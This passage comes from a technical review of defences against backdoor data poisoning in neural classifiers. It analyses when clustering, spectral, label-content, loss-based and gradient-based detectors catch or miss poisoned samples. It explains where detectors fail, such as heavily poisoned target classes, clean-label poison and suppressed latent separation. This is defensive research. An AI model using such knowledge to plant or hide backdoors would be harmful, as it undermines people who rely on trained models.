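Tamang calls this spectral failure unexplained. The mixture model suggests a cause, since the gap between the expected scores of poisoned and clean samples is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, this factor falls from 0.82 to 0.33 and then to zero. For two bell-shaped groups of equal variance $\sigma^2$ with means a large distance $\delta$ apart, the model gives

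$$A \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A distance of $6.7\sigma$ reproduces the estimate of 0.94 at ε = 33%. With the same distance, the formula predicts 1.00 at 9% and 0.50 at 50%, compared with estimates of 0.97 and 0.58.

The formula also shows why the AUROC doesn't fall in proportion to $1-2\varepsilon$. When the groups start far apart, even a third of the original gap is enough to rank most samples correctly. On the X-rays, $1-2\varepsilon$ never fell below 0.44, and the ranking stayed almost as accurate.

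This match is an inference from three averages and one fitted distance. Testing it would require the positions of the two groups, which Tamang's results don't include. The network had also learned the trigger less well at 1% poisoning, which could explain why the estimate at that rate is below the prediction. The estimate of 0.58 at 50% would make sense if the poisoned images varied more than the clean ones.

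### Combining the two detectors

Tamang also averaged the spectral rank with the clustering flag. The combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the poisoned X-rays. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.968 at 1% poisoning and 0.963 at 5%. At 10% it was 0.545, the same as the spectral score alone, because clustering flagged nothing. Combining detectors gives little protection if both work only when poisoned samples are a minority.

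A stricter rule flagged an image only if it was in a suspicious cluster and also in the top 10% of spectral scores for its class. In one X-ray run with 16.2% of the class poisoned, this rule caught 61.7% of the poison, while clustering alone caught all of it. Even a perfect ranking would have caught no more, because the rule can flag at most 10% of the class. At ε = 28%, it could catch at most 36% of the poison. A fixed percentile cut-off therefore misses more as the poisoning rate rises, however good the scores are.

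### The same poison in one class or five

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether ε matters more than the overall rate. Yuan and colleagues ran ten single-target attacks on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 10% for dirty-label attacks and 5% for clean-label ones, so ε was about 50% in every case. Activation clustering detected none of the poisoned samples in any of them. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the high rate was the cause.

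They then split the same total number of poisoned images among five target classes. Each class received about 1,000 alongside its 5,000 clean images, which lowered ε to about 17%. The table shows how this affected activation clustering and SCAn.

| Attack, at a poisoning rate of 10% | Clustering: one target (ε = 50%) | Clustering: five targets (ε ≈ 17%) | SCAn: one target | SCAn: five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
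| BadNets | 0% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 0% |
| Blended | 0% | 79.7% | 99.6% | 0% |
| LF (low-frequency pattern) | 0% | 99.7% | 95.6% | 0% |
| SSBA (a different trigger for each image) | 0% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 0% |

The dataset, the network and the overall rate were the same in both cases, so the improvement in clustering strongly suggests that ε had caused its earlier poor performance. SCAn did worse than before, probably because half of the ten classes were now poisoned and the targets no longer stood out. Clustering did less well, at 58.1%, when each of the five classes had its own trigger.

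Spectral filtering gave erratic results at ε = 50%. Based on the published rates, it removed about 1,420 images in each of the Blended and LF runs. Almost all of the removed images were poisoned in the Blended run, but only two were in the LF run. When clean and poisoned images have nearly equal average scores, small differences in spread could determine which group has the most extreme scores.

The comparison also casts doubt on the robustness of *ASSET*, which caught only 20% of the poisoned samples on average on CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues say that using a different network from the original work may have affected this result.

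### One rate on three datasets

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests detection on three datasets. At a poisoning rate of 1%, poisoned images make up 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10, 50% on CIFAR-100 and 67% on Tiny ImageNet. The share rises because the datasets have 10, 100 and 200 classes, so each class is a smaller part of the training set. The table shows the share of poison caught for two attacks, Blended and BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image.

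| Data, at a poisoning rate of 1% | ε | SPECTRE: Blended | SPECTRE: BPP | SCAn: Blended | SCAn: BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% | Missed the class |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 20.2% | 93.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 50.8% | 82.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

SPECTRE got worse at the higher poisoning rates even though it was given the target class and the number of poisoned images. Its 50.8% for Blended on Tiny ImageNet is close to the minimum possible, 50%. The class held 1,000 poisoned and 500 clean images, and SPECTRE removed 1,000, so at least 500 of those had to be poisoned. It removed about 490 of the 500 clean images, the reversal that the mixture model predicts once most of the class is poisoned.

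*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that SPECTRE became significantly worse as the number of poisoned images rose from 500 to 5,000. If those images were all added to a single CIFAR-10 class, ε, the poisoned fraction of that class, would rise from 9% to 50%.

SCAn has more trouble at low poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, it identified the target class in one of seven attacks at a 1% rate and in all four attacks at 5%, where it caught 90% to 100% of the poisoned samples. The attacks differed between the two rates, so the comparison is loose, but Yuan and colleagues found a similar weakness at 1%, where SCAn identified the correct class less than 20% of the time.

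### Where the middle range begins and ends

The table lists the poisoning rates at which each method worked or failed in these experiments and in those of Hayase and colleagues. The rates are approximate limits because the studies used different networks and triggers.

| Method | Too little poison | Good results | Too much poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering with a size limit | Almost none caught at 5% on CIFAR-10 | 4% to 28% on X-rays, 9% to 33% on CIFAR-10 | None caught at 50% |
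| Spectral signatures | Some weak attacks partly missed at 5% | 9% to 33% on CIFAR-10 | Erratic or close to guessing at 50% |
| SPECTRE | None of 15 images found at 0.3% | 0.6% to 9% for single-trigger attacks | Removed mostly clean images in some attacks at 50% and above |
| SCAn | Most target classes missed at 9% to 10% | 33% to 67% in most attacks | No consistent limit, but it can discard the wrong group above 50% |

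The lowest poisoning rate at which detection works depends on the data as well as the method. Activation clustering caught nearly all the poison on X-rays at 4%, but almost none on CIFAR-10 at 5%. The best settings can also change with the amount of poison, which a defender usually doesn't know. For models of program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that a spectral filter should examine many directions when there is little poison and few when there is a lot.

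Known clean samples can remove the upper limit, as they did for CCA-UD. Yang and colleagues reconstruct each sample's representation as a mixture of 30 clean samples from its class, then look for a shift shared by the reconstruction errors. The method caught at least 98% of the poisoned samples in all 30 combinations of attack and dataset, with ε between about 9% and 91%. They didn't test smaller values of ε in these comparisons, and the method assumes a single target class.

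Detection can fail even when the defender has clean samples. Yuan and colleagues' method compares the gradients of suspect samples with those of a clean one. In most of their own tests, it caught about 90% of the poison at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. But when Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it caught none of the poison in three of the four clean-label attacks.

For a defender without clean samples, which limit matters depends largely on the number of classes. With many classes, an attacker can exceed the upper limit by poisoning only a small fraction of the whole dataset.

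## Defences that compare labels with content or concentrate the poison first

Within-class detection is limited because it treats the poison as a group inside its class. A defender can avoid these limits by checking whether each sample's label fits its content, which works the same way however many samples are poisoned. Another approach is to build a subset of the data in which poison is far more common and use it to train a model that recognises poison.

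### Clusters that ignore the labels

A stop sign with a sticker and a false label still looks like a stop sign. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, use this in a method they call LABOR:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data as usual. It learns the backdoor, so it assigns the poisoned samples to the target class.
2. Cluster the same samples without using their labels, into as many clusters as there are classes. For most images, Luo and colleagues use MoCo, a self-supervised method similar to SimCLR. For sound, text and network traffic, they use k-means.
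3. Have a person look at a few random samples from each cluster and name it after the class that most of them belong to.
4. Remove every sample whose cluster name differs from the classifier's output, then retrain.

Step 3 takes little work. If a share $a$ of a cluster belongs to its main class, the chance that more than half of $n$ random samples show that class is

$$P=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}a^k(1-a)^{n-k}.$$

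With $a$ = 80% and $n$ = 15, this is 99.6%, so a person can name the ten clusters of CIFAR-10 from 150 images. At $a$ = 70%, it falls to 95%. With 200 classes, about ten clusters would lack a clear majority for the right name at that rate, and a wrong name could make the defender lose most of a class. Choosing the most common class, even without a majority, would reduce this risk.

Clustering mistakes cause many more false alarms than misses. A clean image placed in the wrong cluster almost always triggers a false alarm, but a poisoned image goes undetected only if it is placed in the target class's cluster. On CIFAR-10, MoCo put 82.5% of images in the right cluster. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other nine classes, only about 2% of the poisoned images would go undetected. The real figure depends on the classes, since ship images are more likely to be clustered with planes than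 with frogs.

| Data | Poisoned samples | Samples removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 CT scans | 10 | 29 | 87.6% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5,253 | 99.7% | 11.7% |
| Spoken digits | 1,000 | 1,473 | 99.2% | 10.4% |
| Film reviews | 250 | 576 | 92.6% | 7.8% |
| Consumer complaints | 3,000 | 6,389 | 99.6% | 14.8% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 10,000 | 28,579 | 93.3% | 12.4% |

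On CIFAR-10, at least 4,753 of the removed images were clean, almost a tenth of all the clean data. The retrained network still scored 92.7% on ordinary images, compared with 93.0% before.

Attack success after retraining stayed near 10% as the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 1% to 7%, which raises the within-class share ε from 9% to 41%. In the ImageNet test, ε was about 95%, far above the point where outlier scores reverse. If the test includes images of the target class, some of the remaining success may be those images classified correctly. They would produce a success rate of about 10% with ten balanced classes, but only half a percentage point of the 12.4% on ImageNet.

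The removal counts are harder to trust than the results after retraining. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker took 5,000 images in total, drawn from every class, and relabelled each as the next class. LABOR removed 4,732 images, so it must have left at least 268 poisoned ones, yet attack success fell from 62% to 9.6%. For the film reviews, a clustering accuracy of 86.4% implies about 3,400 misplaced reviews. LABOR removed 576 in total, which would make sense only if the classifier repeated most of the clustering mistakes.

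### A pretrained model as a second opinion

The defender can also take the second opinion from a model that never saw the poisoned data. CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, combine it with the backdoored classifier. For a sample $x$ with label $y$, they compute two scores:

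$$s_{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x), \qquad s_{\text{model}} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x).$$

A high CLIP score means the label doesn't fit the picture. A low model score after only five passes through the data means the classifier learned the sample unusually quickly, perhaps because of a trigger.

The method ranks all samples by each score. It treats a sample as suspicious if its CLIP score is among the highest 10% or its model score is among the lowest 10%. It treats a sample as clean if it is outside both the highest 20% of CLIP scores and the lowest 20% of model scores. It puts the remaining, doubtful samples in neither group. These cut-offs apply to the whole dataset, so they don't depend on how much of the target class is poisoned.

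Xu and colleagues then fine-tune the backdoored classifier to fit the labels of the clean subset, stop fitting the labels of the suspicious subset, and move towards CLIP's predictions on the suspicious subset. On CIFAR-10, this cut average attack success over eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Splitting the data and repairing the network took less than three minutes.

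The next table shows average attack success when the split used only one of the scores.

| Scores used | Fixed triggers | Dynamic triggers | Clean-label poison | Only labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| Backdoored model only | 1.0% | 57.7% | 1.3% | 38.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The last column includes FLIP. Without a trigger in the training images, the network has no shortcut to learn early, but each false label still does not match its image.

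Xu and colleagues also report average attack success after the defence of 1.0% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 0.2% at 10%. The figure for 10% needs some caution because, for seven of the eleven attacks, the results without a defence are identical to those published for a 5% rate. The two tables may therefore partly describe the same networks.

### Correct labels and weak features

Any method that relies only on this comparison misses poison with a correct label. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that LABOR can't detect it, and suggest combining LABOR with a defence such as *ASSET*. In the table above, clean-label attacks still had a 46.4% success rate when the CLIP score was used alone, and only the backdoored model's score brought them close to zero. The comparison also flags accidental labelling mistakes, so a mismatch isn't proof of an attack.

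The comparison also needs features that describe the content well. When Luo and colleagues replaced MoCo with plain k-means on CIFAR-10, clustering accuracy fell from 82.5% to 75.6%. LABOR then removed 5,863 images instead of 5,253, and attack success after retraining rose slightly, from 11.7% to 12.9%.

CLIP can be much worse than that on unfamiliar images. Xu and colleagues tested their defence on 17 datasets, and one attack still succeeded 100% of the time on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. CLIP recognised only 13.4% of the digits, barely better than guessing among ten. With versions of CLIP trained on different data, which recognised 27.7% and 38.8% of the digits, attack success fell to 15.2% and 2.6%. On a set of medical images with two classes, a general CLIP model was 52.3% accurate, and attack success was 69.5%. With a version trained for medicine, accuracy was 62.7% and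 attack success was 6.1%.

CLIP's margin over guessing seems to matter more than its accuracy. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's answers until it was only 11.6% accurate on CIFAR-100, which is still more than eleven times better than guessing among a hundred classes. The defence still held attack success to 5% or less.

### Isolating the samples learned first

A defender who can use the network's own response to the poison needs neither a person nor an outside model. Li and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, anti-backdoor learning, in 2021. It relies on the fact that the loss on poisoned samples falls early in training.

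Simply deleting the samples with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned samples keep a high loss, and for some attacks, 50 or 100 missed images are enough to install the backdoor. If training continues for long, many clean samples reach a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore changed the training loss to keep the two groups apart. If $\ell$ is a sample's ordinary loss, the network minimises

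$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

When a sample's loss is above 0.5, training proceeds as usual. When the loss is below 0.5, meaning the network gives the label a probability of more than 61%, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean samples tends to stay near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned samples falls so quickly that many get past this level.

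After 20 passes through the data, the method isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then continues training on the rest while increasing the loss on the isolated samples:

$$L = \text{average loss on the rest} - \text{average loss on the isolated samples}.$$

Unlearning can work even if the isolated set contains only some of the poison. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the set can hold at most 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. All 5,000 share a trigger and a target label, so unlearning the link between the two on 500 images can weaken it for the rest. Over ten attacks, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. In a test on BadNets with a larger isolated set, attack success was 3.0% after unlearning, compared with 11.2% after deleting the isolated images and retraining from scratch.

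Li and colleagues kept isolating 1% of the data as they raised the poisoning rate to 50%. At that rate, poison made up about 83% of the target class if it all came from other classes. After the defence, four attacks succeeded between 5% and 27% of the time. At 70% poison, the success rate was still 5% for BadNets, but it was 62% for Blended and 69% for an attack whose trigger changes with the image. Li and colleagues note that nobody should train on data this heavily poisoned.

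The method depends on the lowest-loss samples being poisoned. This failed in BackdoorBench's test of a clean-label attack, where, at the lower rate, none of the 500 isolated images were poisoned. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, attacks still succeeded 43.7% of the time on average after anti-backdoor learning, and almost 100% of the time for the two attacks that change only labels. Later methods try to isolate the poison more carefully. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes one that adapts the split during training and another that reduces false positives step by step.

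### Training a model to be backdoored

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) strengthens the backdoor by choosing which part of the poisoned dataset to train on. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all 5,000 are in the half with the lowest loss, keeping only that half doubles the share of poison from 10% to 20%. A network trained on that half learns the trigger better and the ordinary classes worse, so more of the poisoned images have the lowest losses when the images are next ranked.

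Their method, HARVEY, has four stages:

1. Train an ordinary network for 20 passes and keep the half of the data with the lowest loss.
2. Train a new reference model on this subset, then make it unlearn the samples that currently look clean. Use it to score the full dataset and divide it into a suspicious part and a clean part. The half of the suspicious part with the lowest loss becomes the next training subset, with a few samples added to keep every class represented. Repeat this for 20 rounds.
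3. Check the suspicious part again with the reference model from the first round. By the last round, the model favours the target class so strongly that it also gives clean images of that class a low loss. The first-round model still knows enough about ordinary images to rescue many of them.
4. Train the final network on everything that now counts as clean.

Because each round scores the full dataset again, a poisoned sample that missed one subset can enter the next.

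HARVEY scores samples with the reverse cross-entropy loss, which equals $C(1-p_y)$ for a constant $C$ and a label with predicted probability $p_y$. The cut-off is $C/2$, so a sample is suspicious if the reference model gives its label a probability above 50%. Zhao and Wressnegger report that this loss separates clean and poisoned samples better than ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. But both losses depend only on $p_y$ and rank samples in the same order, so the advantage must come from the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.69 on ordinary cross-entropy would give the same split. Their comparison used 5.0, which counts a sample as clean only if its label has a probability below 0.7%, and this lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points.

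The table shows results for six attacks. The poisoning rate was 10% for all but the clean-label attack, which poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset, and all of it on Tiny ImageNet.

| Data and network | Poison caught, average | Poisoned share of the discarded data, average | Attack success after | Clean accuracy, undefended and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.7% | 66% | 0.5% to 1.2% | 93.7%, 93.6% |
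| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 99.7% | 67% | 0.3% to 1.8% | 89.6%, 88.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 100% | 88% | 0% to 0.01% | 97.3%, 96.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 99.7% | 91% | 0% to 0.5% | 57.0%, 57.1% |

For the dirty-label attacks, ε was about 50% on CIFAR-10, a level at which activation clustering with a size limit fails, and 95% on Tiny ImageNet. HARVEY found 99% of the clean-label poison on Tiny ImageNet, although the target class had no clean images left for comparison.

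The approach also did better than looking for clean data first. Huang and colleagues' defence ranks samples with a network whose features were learned without labels, and keeps the half that looks cleanest. In the ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-10, this defence isolated only 60% of the poison on average. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the difference to backdoors being much easier to learn than the ordinary task, which makes a model that specialises in poison easier to train than one that reliably recognises clean images.

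On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, HARVEY barely changed ResNet-18's accuracy (93.8%, against 93.9% for ordinary training), but the whole process took nearly twice as long. At a poisoning rate of 20%, attack success stayed below 2%, but accuracy fell to between 89.6% and 92.1%. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an attacker who fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean image so that HARVEY will isolate the copies instead of the poison. Attack success after the defence was at most 2.6%.

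All six attacks, however, put a trigger in the training images. Xu and colleagues found that the images FLIP mislabels tend to have a high loss. The first stage could therefore leave most of them out of the low-loss half, in which case the later rounds would concentrate the wrong samples.

### Grouping data by what it teaches a network

Besides a low loss, another sign that samples belong together is that training on some of them helps a network classify the others. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) use this sign to group data in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*. Learning to label stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs doesn't help a network classify ordinary signs, nor does learning ordinary signs help it give the stickered ones that false label.

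Let $e(S\mid T)$ be the expected error on subset $S$ of a network trained on a random fraction of $S$ and $T$ together, and $e(S)$ the error when $T$ is empty. The two subsets are incompatible if adding either one to the training data doesn't reduce the error on the other:

$$e(S)\le e(S\mid T), \qquad e(T)\le e(T\mid S).$$

Suppose that every clean subset is incompatible with every poisoned one. Jin and colleagues prove that the smallest subset with the lowest possible error, $e^*$, is then either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. If it had a clean part $U$ and a poisoned part $V$, its error would satisfy

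$$(|U|+|V|)\,e^* = |U|\,e(U\mid V)+|V|\,e(V\mid U) \ge |U|\,e(U)+|V|\,e(V).$$

At least one part would then have an error no higher than $e^*$ by itself. That part would be a smaller subset with the lowest error, which contradicts the assumption.

Testing every subset is impossible, so the practical algorithm approximates the search. It trains a network briefly on a quarter of the current subset, scores all the remaining data, keeps the samples with the lowest loss and repeats this with a smaller subset each time. On CIFAR-10, eight such searches divide the data into eight parts, and the procedure runs three times to give 24 parts. A separate network is trained on each part, then votes on the class of every sample. The defence keeps a sample if the most common vote matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half of its class.

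The theory behind the vote requires at least half of the whole dataset to be clean, but not half of each class. It also assumes that each part is either clean or poisoned, so the poison must be concentrated in a few parts.

Jin and colleagues tested the defence on 165 combinations of attack, dataset and amount of poison, and counted it as successful in the 134 where it kept attack success below 1%. In 29 of the 165, attack success was already below 1% without any defence. The last column of the table excludes those 29.

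| Poisoned share of the source class | Successful defences | Successful defences, working attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 of 55 | 33 of 38 |
| 10% | 48 of 55 | 40 of 47 |
| 20% | 36 of 55 | 32 of 51 |

(For clean-label attacks, the source and target classes are the same. Some attacks spread the poison over several classes.)

In the standard attack on CIFAR-10, with one source class and one target class, incompatibility clustering succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, activation clustering in five and spectral signatures in one. The comparison depends on the training set-up, since spectral signatures succeeded in nine cases when the final network trained for twice as long. Incompatibility clustering typically removed about 3,700 clean images, and clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 91%.

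The success rate is lower at 20% poison because the defence, when it failed, often missed almost all the poisoned images. With birds labelled as dogs, it missed 44 of 250 poisoned images and 47 of 500, but 981 of 1,000. The vote probably explains this. If the search fails to concentrate the poison and spreads 1,000 poisoned images evenly over eight parts, each part contains 125, or 2% of its data. That can be enough to install the backdoor in most of the voting networks, which then accept the false labels. With 250 images, each part would contain only about 31. HARVEY uses a backdoored model to detect poison by treating a confident prediction of the given label as evidence of it, but here the same prediction is a vote to keep the sample.

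## Missed poison and false alarms

Clean-label poison comes from the target class, so only the trigger and any other change the attacker made to the image can distinguish it from clean samples. If the network responds weakly to those changes, the poisoned samples lie among the clean ones and a detector misses them. Detectors also flag classes that contain no poison.

### Poison from the target class

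Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested spectral signatures on correctly labelled poison with no visible trigger. They ran ten tests, each with a network trained to distinguish two ImageNet classes. The target class held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, so 11% of it was poison. At about that share, the method had found nearly all the dirty-label poison on CIFAR-10. The poisoned class was also identified in advance, which made the filter's task easier.

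In each test, the filter removed the 135 images with the highest scores, 15% of the class. (The paper's total, "out of 800", excludes the poisoned images.) In eight of the ten tests, none of the 135 was poisoned. In the other two, the filter removed 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images.

The filter found 63 poisoned images over the ten tests, which is worse than chance. Choosing 135 images at random in each test would have found about 150. In most tests, the poison must have been closer to the class mean than ordinary clean images were, at least along the direction the filter used, and an outlier score can't find samples that are unusually typical of their class. The backdoor still worked, with average accuracy on source-class images with the trigger at 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean network.

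The result is limited because, in the main set-up, Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The network's representations couldn't change in response to the poison, so training couldn't amplify the trigger and separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. The attack was weaker when they retrained three layers, but they didn't repeat the detection test. The detection failure is therefore most relevant to people who adapt a pretrained network to a small dataset, which is common practice.

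For networks trained from scratch, the evidence is mixed. Yuan and colleagues tested two clean-label attacks, SIG and CTRL, on CIFAR-10. Other researchers had designed CTRL for self-supervised learning. Activation clustering caught none of the poison from either attack, and spectral signatures caught 0% of the SIG images and 0.4% of the CTRL images. But half of the target class was poisoned, and both methods struggle at that share whether or not the poison is mislabelled. SCAn, which can handle that share, caught 99.5% of the SIG images and none of the CTRL images. Clean-label poison can evidently form its own group, but whether it does depends on the attack.

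The spectral result for CTRL resembles the one on ImageNet. The published rates imply that the filter removed about 7,500 images, or 15% of the dataset. If it removed 15% of every class, 750 came from the target class, and only 10 of these were poisoned. Choosing 750 images from that class at random would have caught about 375 poisoned ones. The poisoned images again seem to have varied less than the clean ones, perhaps because the trigger gave them something in common.

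In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean samples separate under many existing attacks, but also showed that an attacker can suppress the separation.

### Clean classes that look poisoned

In the CTRL test, activation clustering also flagged 9.9% of the clean images, about 4,700. The target class had only 2,500 clean images left, so at least 2,200 of the false alarms came from classes with no poisoned images.

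False alarms are to be expected when a class has distinct subclasses, like the male and female speakers in the speech model. The silhouette score can't rule them out, because two natural subclasses can also be well separated.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, tested the silhouette score on networks that nobody had poisoned. They first searched 56 downloaded models for patterns that happened to work as triggers, and found 315. They then used ImageNet models to compute scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained images with such a pattern. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers, so no threshold could have separated the two.

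The failure to detect the triggered images reveals little about data poisoning, because those triggers were never in the training data. Training therefore gave the networks no separate response to them, and Tao and colleagues attribute the overlap to the triggers' use of normal features. The high scores of the clean sets are more troubling because they don't depend on the triggers. Some may be due to chance, as the ImageNet validation set has only about 50 images per class, but a defender who relied on a fixed silhouette threshold would still have flagged many clean classes as poisoned.

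### What a 3% false alarm rate means

In two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Tamang's clustering wrongly flagged roughly 3% of the images, or about 1,500 of 50,000.

If $T$ is the true positive rate, $F$ the false positive rate and $p$ the poisoning rate, the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

If a detector catches every poisoned sample and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones ($F$ = 3%), then 79% of the samples it flags are poisoned when the poisoning rate is 10%. With the same detector, this share falls to 14% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and to under 2% at 0.05%.

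Most datasets are presumably clean, so a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. If one dataset in a hundred is poisoned, and a detector flags every poisoned dataset and 40% of clean ones, only about 2.5% of the datasets it flags are poisoned. An alarm alone is then a poor reason to accuse whoever supplied the data.

The harm from 1,500 false alarms depends on which images are removed. If they are spread evenly over ten classes of 5,000 images, each class loses 3%, which would hardly affect accuracy. But a clustering method removes whole clusters. If all 1,500 come from one class, that class loses 30% of its images, possibly including every example of one subclass. For example, if a class of warning signs loses all its pedestrian-crossing signs, the retrained network may no longer recognise them.

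### Comparing gradients instead of positions

Some newer detectors don't rely on where a sample lies in one layer. AGPD, which Yuan and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, measures how the network's output depends on a layer's activations. A backdoored network may bring poisoned and clean samples to nearly the same place, but the directions that lead there should differ because the inputs are very different.

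For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $f_y$ be the network's score for that label and $a_{ij}$ the activations at position $(i,j)$ of a layer's $H \times W$ grid. AGPD computes the average gradient

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial a_{ij}}.$$

Comparing gradients at the last hidden layer would not separate poisoned samples from clean ones with the same label. The score is linear in that layer's activations, $w_y\cdot r(x)+b_y$, so its gradient is $w_y$ for every sample labelled $y$. The useful differences are in earlier layers, and AGPD uses whichever layer makes a class stand out most.

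To find the target class, it compares each gradient with two others: that of a known clean sample $x_0$, and that of $x_*$, the sample in the class whose gradient points furthest away from it. If $c_0(x_i)$ and $c_*(x_i)$ are the cosines of the two angles, the class score is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_0(x_i)-c_*(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

In a class where all gradients point roughly the same way, the two cosines are similar and $\rho$ is small. If the class instead consists of two tight groups whose gradients have a cosine of $c$ between them, every sample matches one reference and differs from the other, so each term is $(1-c)^2$ and $\rho = 1-c$, whatever the share of poison. This would explain why AGPD works on half-poisoned classes. It also suggests a weakness, because a single odd sample in a clean class, such as one mislabelled by accident, could raise $\rho$ almost as much.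 The method has an option to average over several of the furthest samples, which should reduce this risk.

AGPD flags a class whose $\rho$ is far above the median, using the same cut-off as SCAn. In each round, it removes the samples in that class whose gradients are close to $x_*$ and far from $x_0$, then picks a new $x_*$. Finally, it goes back to the round at which the remaining samples' scores stopped changing.

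The tests covered poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. The main ones used 10% for dirty-label attacks and 5% for clean-label attacks. In these, AGPD caught an average of 96.7% of the poison on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet, with a false positive rate of 0.14%. It caught at least 99.7% of the SIG and CTRL images that clustering had missed. For all eight attacks compared, poisoned and clean samples had higher silhouette scores in gradients than in activations, but the gain ranged from 0.21 for Blended to 0.01 for an attack whose trigger changes with the image.

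AGPD missed 497 of 5,000 BadNets images, its weakest result for an ordinary attack. That many poisoned images would normally be enough to install a backdoor, but after filtering and retraining, the attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time. If the attack drew its images from all ten classes, about 500 already belonged to the target class, and these are probably the ones AGPD missed. They carry the trigger but have correct labels, so training on them does little to make the network override an image's real content.

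The method still needs at least one verified clean sample per class, and the main tests used ten. It also depends on a strong backdoor. Against a clean-label version of Blended that succeeded 51% of the time, AGPD caught none of the poisoned samples when it used a single furthest sample. With 200, it caught 99.5% but wrongly flagged 11% of the clean images. The failures Yang and colleagues found are another reason not to treat clean-label poison as solved.

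### The loss after training has settled

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, follow each sample through training. Anti-backdoor learning, described earlier, does this too, but it assumes that the loss on poisoned samples falls early. Gao and colleagues show that this isn't always true. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs very little poison, the loss on poisoned images stayed above that on clean images throughout. Their method, Telltale, therefore looks for any difference in the pattern of the loss, in either direction:

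1. Train the network as usual and record every sample's loss after each pass through the data.
2. Discard the record up to the point where training levels off, because the two kinds of sample differ more clearly afterwards.
3. Compress what remains with a small neural network to reduce noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into waves, and keep the amplitude and phase of each wave.
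5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, the density-based method that CCA-UD also uses, and remove the samples that lie apart from the clean ones.

In the paper's tests, removing the fourth step, which applies a Fourier transform, lowered detection to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate to 40.1%. The reason is less clear than the paper suggests, since a Fourier transform preserves the distances between samples up to a constant factor. The benefit must come from separating amplitude and phase, or from the change of scale, which affects how DBSCAN's fixed radius groups the samples.

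The poisoning rates ranged from 0.05% to 5%. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, Telltale caught 98.3% of the poison at 0.5% and 99.5% at 5%, with false positive rates of about 0.2%. Narcissus poisoned only 0.05% of the data, or 25 images. Telltale caught 96% of them, while CT, a detector that deliberately confuses the network about clean data, caught 12%. Telltale also worked on sound, on text, and on a network that estimates people's ages, which has no classes to examine one at a time.

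Some of the poisoned images that clustering missed were harmless. In an attack that slightly warps each picture, it missed 67 images, but the backdoored network didn't assign 40 of them to the target class, so those 40 had failed to poison the network.

Gao and colleagues also ran the detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, a test that many papers leave out:

| Method | False positive rate on clean CIFAR-10 | Clean images flagged |
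|---|---|---|
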